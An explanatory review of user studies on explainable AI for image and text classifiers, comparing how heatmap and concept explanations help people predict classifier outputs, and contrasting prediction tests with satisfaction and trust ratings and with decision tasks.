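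The result for CRAFT is much harder to explain. Participants who were shown CRAFT explanations scored 94.5% on huskies in the first experiment but only 60.5% in this one, below the baseline. With more than thirty people in each group, a 34-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible cause is the format of the explanations. Geng and colleagues used boxes for every method so that format would not affect the comparison. But boxes are VisionLogic's normal output, whereas CRAFT's original participants saw typical crops and a heatmap for each concept. A box shows where a concept is, but people have to work out what it is themselves, so the change may have removed the information CRAFT was meant to add. Differences in the photographs, the classifier or how the researchers ran CRAFT could also have contributed.

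If boxes mainly show location, VisionLogic's success with huskies doesn't support the "what" hypothesis. VisionLogic's participants averaged 85.3%, close to the 82.5% people reached with Grad-CAM in the original experiment. Finding the background may have been enough in both cases.

Geng and colleagues say their fox results follow the same trend as earlier work because no explanation beat the baseline. However, their baseline group scored 84% after the first session, while the original group scored 59%. In the original test, correctly naming every fox would have scored only 50%. The new baseline group either worked out the classifier's mistakes very quickly or, more probably, saw images on which the classifier made far fewer mistakes. In that case, the new experiment provides little evidence about whether explanations help people understand failures. For the images it used, its estimate of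 VisionLogic's effect is still fairly precise, with a 90% interval from about −6 to +2 points.

### Which results can be compared?

| | Original experiments | CRAFT's experiments | VisionLogic's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 723 | 242 | 465 |
| Recruited from | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| Baseline group | New | Reused from the original | New |
| Second set of images | Leaves | Leaves | Otters and beavers |
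| Format of explanations | Heatmaps | Crops, with or without heatmaps | Boxes |
| Tested the team's own method | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparisons within one experiment are the most reliable, because its groups saw the same photographs and went through the same procedure. Comparing CRAFT with the original heatmaps is less reliable. The photographs were the same, but the researchers recruited the new groups later and accepted workers with 5,000 completed tasks, while the original study required 10,000 or a special qualification.

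VisionLogic's scores shouldn't be ranked against those from the other two papers, even where they use the same measure (a Utility of 1.25 against Grad-CAM's 1.34), because the baselines, participants and explanation formats all differed. Geng and colleagues replaced the leaf images because the original set was no longer available. Their screening excluded 12% of recruits, compared with 37% in the original study. They also kept all the study examples on screen during the test instead of only the latest five. They describe the three study phases as having 5, 10 and 15 images. If these are separate sets rather than running totals, their participants studied 30 images, twice as many as in the original study.

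Their comparison groups may have been different too. People who saw no explanations read in the instructions that they were in the control group, which could have made them try less hard. Geng and colleagues call their uninformative maps "bottom-up saliency maps", as in the original study, but cite the paper that introduced the plain gradient method. The citation may be a mistake, but if they did use gradient maps, the control group shown those maps saw real information about the classifier.

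Both teams with a method of their own found that it worked best on the first two sets of images. This need not involve dishonesty, since researchers know how to set up their own method well and naturally choose a format that suits it. Colin and colleagues had no such stake in the six methods they compared. CRAFT's score dropped from 1.53 to 0.89 when another team ran it, which is a good reason to treat any method's score as provisional until outsiders have tested it in its intended format.

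More recent work doesn't settle the question because it tends to use different material. Baer and colleagues tested heatmaps on line graphs, but they made the explanations themselves, so their results can't be used to rank attribution methods. Poché and colleagues used text classifiers instead of image classifiers, and language models instead of people. In one version of their 2026 experiment, they told the language model to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", which is much the same instruction that human participants get.

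Two findings hold across the image experiments. On huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on an obvious background, each experiment found at least one explanation that raised accuracy by 17 points or more. On foxes, none of the twelve groups that saw explanations clearly beat its baseline. The fox result is weaker evidence than twelve separate failures would be, because nine of the groups share one baseline of about thirty people and the other three probably faced an easier test.

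## What does predicting a classifier measure that rating its explanations does not?

Asking people whether a heatmap helped them is much easier than testing whether it did, and many researchers only ask. Their participants typically rate how much they agree that an explanation is clear, sufficient or trustworthy on a five-point or seven-point scale.

A rating of an explanation records how it seems to the person looking at it. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions of satisfaction and trust. Satisfaction combines feeling that you understand a system with being content with the explanation. Trust is a willingness to depend on what someone or something else will do, without being able to monitor it. Neither definition requires people to be right about the system. Someone who wrongly believes that the husky-and-wolf classifier looks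 at muzzles could be fully satisfied with a map that highlights muzzles.

Forward prediction measures an ability, and researchers can check each prediction against the classifier's output. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that researchers should define understanding in terms of such abilities. Baer and colleagues rely on this account.

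### A study that relies on ratings

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tried to get cleaner heatmaps by changing how they trained the classifier. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images that an algorithm has altered slightly to fool the classifier. A third version added a step that smooths the network's internal activity.

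The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. For each of ten images of clothing and ten of animals and vehicles, they saw one plain gradient map from each version of the classifier, without knowing which version had produced which map. For each map, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification based on the explanation. At the end they saw the three maps side by side and picked the most comprehensible.

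| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (mean rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (mean rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Picked as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Classifier's accuracy on clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Classifier's accuracy on animals and vehicles | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students liked the smoothed maps best, although their average rating of 3.33 was only a little above neutral. They also trusted the classifications of the smoothed version of the classifier more, even though it made about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary version. The smoothed version may deserve more trust in some settings because it is much harder to fool with altered images, but the students could not see that from the maps.

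They called the ordinary maps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better, which suggests they were judging how the maps looked. A map should match the object only if the classifier relies on the object, which the husky-and-wolf classifier did not. Likewise, a noisy map may be accurate if the classifier relies on scattered pixels. When Bhusal and colleagues measured the maps' accuracy automatically, the ordinary maps scored only slightly lower than the smoothed ones (0.22 against 0.23 on clothing, and 0.20 against 0.24 on animals and vehicles).

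Bhusal and colleagues conclude that people *perceive* the smoothed maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, and their design supports that conclusion. The study had no prediction task, so it can't show whether the students understood the smoothed maps any better.

### Do higher ratings go with better predictions?

Kares and colleagues collected both kinds of measure from 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. On each of 12 trials, participants studied three photographs of one class with their maps and estimated what share of that class the classifier labels correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs the classifier would label correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust.

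| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

None of the differences in ratings was significant, but people with Grad-CAM maps estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than both other groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. Grad-CAM also had the highest satisfaction score, so the satisfaction and performance results point in the same direction, although Kares and colleagues say that the two kinds of measure disagree. Judging by the published intervals, Grad-CAM's lead over LIME was about 0.6 standard deviations on the accuracy estimates and 0.2 on satisfaction,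 so the satisfaction ratings may simply have been less sensitive than the performance measures.

The way the maps were presented may also partly explain Grad-CAM's lead. Its maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and guided backpropagation's did not show it. But the original photograph appeared above every map, which should have reduced the advantage.

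The high ratings are more troubling than the lack of differences between them. After reading the instructions and working through two examples, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with these maps. They then got 37% to 40% of their predictions wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Ratings and tests can also rank explanations in opposite orders. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared transparent explanations, which describe how an algorithm works as a whole, with Shapley explanations, which credit each feature of one input with a share of the output. People rated the transparent ones more understandable but did better on tests of understanding with the Shapley ones. However, transparent explanations did better on both ratings and tests of how well people could generalise from an explanation.

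Hase and Bansal tested whether people's ratings of individual explanations were linked to correct predictions. They asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did", regardless of whether the system was right. In the counterfactual test, participants rated the explanation of an original input and then predicted the system's output for an edited version. If people can tell which explanations help them, higher ratings should go with more correct predictions.

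On film reviews, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points, based on 640 answers. On income records, it was −2.6 to +5.3. Hase and Bansal say that ratings do not seem to predict how helpful an explanation is, but acknowledge that they have not ruled out a link. The data are consistent even with a strong link, since a gain of 5 points per step would add up to about 30 points between the lowest rating and the highest. The middle of the film-review interval, about 1 point per step, would add up to only about 7.

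The averages for the five explanation methods don't show a conflict between ratings and accuracy gains either. On income records, LIME had both the highest average rating (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy. On film reviews it again had the highest rating (4.78), but accuracy rose by only one point. The correlation between a method's average rating and its gain is about 0.5 on each dataset. With only five methods, that could easily be chance, so the study is weak evidence for or against a link.

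A rating also depends on when people give it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand something until they have to show it. They gave Shapley-style explanations to non-technical users, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 who were online workers. Participants' sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. People will therefore probably give higher ratings on a questionnaire before any test than on the same questionnaire afterwards.

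### Ratings of correct and incorrect explanations

Baer and colleagues invented both the line graphs and the AI, so they knew exactly how accurate each explanation was, which researchers can only estimate with a real classifier. Each graph was a 200-point random walk with an added peak or dip, 30 points long, that decided the AI's answer.

All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw highlighting at one level of correctness, which is the share of the highlighted stretch that covered the added peak or dip. They made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without, then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

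| Correctness | People | Mean accuracy without feedback | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern | Described only the highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 | 1 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 | 7 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 | 9 |

Few participants scored near the average of .690. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Someone guessing would have a 0.6% chance of scoring 16 or more, so luck can't explain the successful group. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above .75.

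People who learned to predict the AI did so early. In the group with fully correct highlighting, average accuracy was clearly above chance by the seventh practice trial. Average accuracy in the other three groups was never clearly above chance.

Participants also rated five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire that Kares and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues also drew on. Baer and colleagues note that the scale lacks psychometric validation. When the highlighting was fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. Agreement was 40% when the highlighting was 70% correct and 37% when it was 55% correct, even though these two groups predicted the classifier little better than guessing.

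Averaged over the four groups, the five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most). Their correlations with accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43 in the group with fully correct highlighting and mostly near zero in the other groups.

A low correlation between ratings and scores was almost inevitable in the two groups with the least correct highlighting, because their scores differed mainly through lucky and unlucky guesses. Even if people had rated their own ability perfectly, the correlation would have been only about 0.5. At 85% correctness it could have reached about 0.8, because some people in that group really did predict better than others, so the near-zero correlations there are more informative. But with only 51 people in each group, a drop from 0.43 to zero is modest evidence of a real difference, and a drop from 0.28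 to zero could easily be chance.

Baer and colleagues also divided the group with fully correct highlighting by score. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy among the 23 people who scored 0.80 or more (0.21 to 0.33) and hardly at all among the other 28 (−0.15 to 0.10). They warn that these figures are hard to interpret because people were divided by the outcome under study.

If the pattern is real, ratings are least informative when researchers most need them. Someone looking at a misplaced highlight can't know it is misplaced, and can form a clear, satisfying idea of a rule the classifier doesn't follow. Researchers testing a new attribution method on a real classifier don't know how correct the method's maps are, so they can't tell whether participants' ratings are informative.

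### Can people predict well without understanding?

Of the 23 people who predicted best with fully correct highlighting, only 12 named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one and two said they had found none. Some of these 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words, since abstract wiggles are hard to describe. Others may have learned to link the shape under the highlighting with an answer, without forming any idea of what the AI was doing. A single written question can't distinguish between these possibilities.

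People can also predict a classifier's output for a photograph without understanding the classifier, by copying its output for a similar study picture. Researchers could detect this with test pictures that differ from a study picture only in the cue, such as the same dog in the same pose on grass instead of snow. A participant who copies will answer "wolf", while one who has learned that the background matters will answer "husky".

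A participant may also have learned a rule that is only partly right. "A white background means wolf" gives the same answers as "snow means wolf" unless the test includes white sand, a white wall or snow at dusk. If the two rules give different answers on only two of twenty test pictures, a participant using the wrong one still scores 90%, though they would do much worse on pictures of white beaches. Researchers could detect the mistake by including more pictures that separate the two rules, but only if they think of the alternative rule in advance.

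With a real classifier, the researchers may not know the full rule either. Baer and colleagues could mark a written answer right or wrong because they had written the rule themselves. Colin and colleagues had good reason to believe that their husky-and-wolf classifier relied on the background, but nobody can fully explain how an ImageNet classifier distinguishes a kit fox from a red fox. In such cases, predictions are easier to mark than descriptions because researchers can compare them with the classifier's outputs without knowing its rule.

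People who predict a classifier poorly may still have learned something about it. When the highlighting was 85% correct, 17 people named the right pattern, but nine of them scored below .80. With fully correct highlighting, only two of the 14 people who named the pattern scored that low. The nine may have known to look for peaks and dips but looked partly in the wrong place, because the highlighting had shifted. The coding may also have been generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

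Similarly, a person might learn that the leaf classifier relies on the spacing of the veins but be unable to judge that spacing in a small photograph. If the researchers know the rule, they can tell it to one group and see how well that group predicts the classifier. If even this group does badly, the rule is hard to apply, and low scores with heatmaps don't prove that the heatmaps failed to convey it.

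### Does predicting an AI help people work with it?

People who use a classifier can usually see its output and have to decide whether to accept it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to such decisions.

Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who were given explanations saw one kind for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest.

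In the prediction task, 183 people saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation and an explanation, 19 had the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction task** | | |
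| Accuracy overall | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People preferred similar plates in the prediction task and ingredient lists in the decision task. Trust followed the same pattern, with similar plates scoring higher in the prediction task (3.55 against 3.40 out of 5) and ingredient lists scoring higher in the decision task (3.68 against 3.44). But people in the decision task caught more of the AI's mistakes with similar plates, so choosing the more popular explanation would have left them more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

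The case against prediction accuracy is narrower, because the two tasks disagreed only about plates on which the AI was wrong. The prediction task showed no difference between the explanations, and neither did overall accuracy in the decision task, which works out at about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. Missing the difference on the AI's mistakes is still a serious failure, because helping people catch mistakes is a large part of what explanations are for.

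The prediction task also differed from a study-then-predict experiment. It had no separate study phase, and people saw each plate's explanation while making their prediction for that plate. Since participants knew the true fat content, someone who always predicted that the classifier would be correct would have scored about 75%, well above the 64% that people achieved. Everyone in the prediction task saw explanations, so it could not have forecast the decision task's other main result, that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. The findings cast doubt on the general assumption that prediction scores carry over to decisions, but they do not directly test the protocol that Colin and colleagues used.

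Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the prediction task said the ingredient lists took more thought, and those in the decision task may have avoided that effort by relying on the AI. The researchers also had 11 people think aloud during the decision task, and eight preferred similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them engage with the explanations more, though eight out of 11 could easily be chance.

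For image heatmaps, the nearest decision study is *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). In it, 320 online participants saw photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Most groups also saw a visual explanation. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and the researchers had altered the rest so that the classifier mislabeled them.

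| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| ExtremalPerturb map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM maps made almost no difference to these decisions, although they had raised prediction accuracy by 21 points in the husky-and-wolf test. On dog breeds, the ExtremalPerturb maps and the similar images made people significantly worse.

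The mix of photographs affects these results too. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and reweighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, people who saw only the label and confidence beat the classifier alone by 4 points, and people with heatmaps beat it by 6 to 8. Heatmaps made without the classifier also helped, so some of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object.

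The husky-and-wolf classifier had one simple flaw that people could discover over several examples, whereas the participants of Nguyen and colleagues judged a thousand ImageNet classes or 120 breeds of dog. Comparing the two studies therefore does not isolate the effect of the task. The contrast does show that a large gain in predicting one classifier does not guarantee better decisions with another.

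### Is prediction a minimum requirement?

Baer and colleagues accept that predicting an AI well may not lead to better decisions, but they defend the prediction test as a minimum requirement. They argue that if an explanation can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting, where they have nothing else to go on, it is unlikely to help them make decisions in practice.

This argument is convincing for uses that depend on anticipating the classifier. Someone deciding whether to use the husky-and-wolf classifier in a snowy region needs to know how it will classify new photographs. If people still can't predict this after seeing a heatmap, the heatmap hasn't given them the information they need.

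The argument for testing prediction is less convincing when people only have to check one output at a time. In one example from Buçinca and colleagues, the simulated AI listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. Anyone who compares that list with the plate can see that the AI is wrong and should be ignored, even if they can't predict its output for the next plate. An explanation that exposes mistakes in this way could fail a study-then-predict test and still be useful. Researchers evaluating explanations for this use should test whether people catch mistakes.

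### When ratings are the right measure

Ratings suit questions about people's experience. A hospital may want to know whether patients find an explanation respectful and clear, or whether radiologists find a heatmap so tiring that they will switch it off, and a prediction test measures neither. Buçinca and colleagues also suggest that trust and preference may predict whether people will ignore an AI entirely, and an explanation can't help anyone who ignores it. Since preferences reversed between their two tasks, researchers should collect ratings while people do the work the explanation is meant for.

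Comments can also reveal faults that a score would not. Bhusal and colleagues learned from comments that students found some maps too noisy and others sharp but incomplete, which they could not have learned from prediction accuracy alone.

Assessing trust requires both kinds of measure. A rating can show that people trust a classifier more after seeing its heatmaps, but whether they should trust it more depends on how often it is right and whether they can tell when it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend using ratings to complement performance measures.

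Collecting both predictions and ratings from the same people also reveals overconfidence, as it did in Baer and colleagues' experiment among those who saw the least correct highlighting. People who wrongly think they understand a classifier have no reason to ask for help or check its output.
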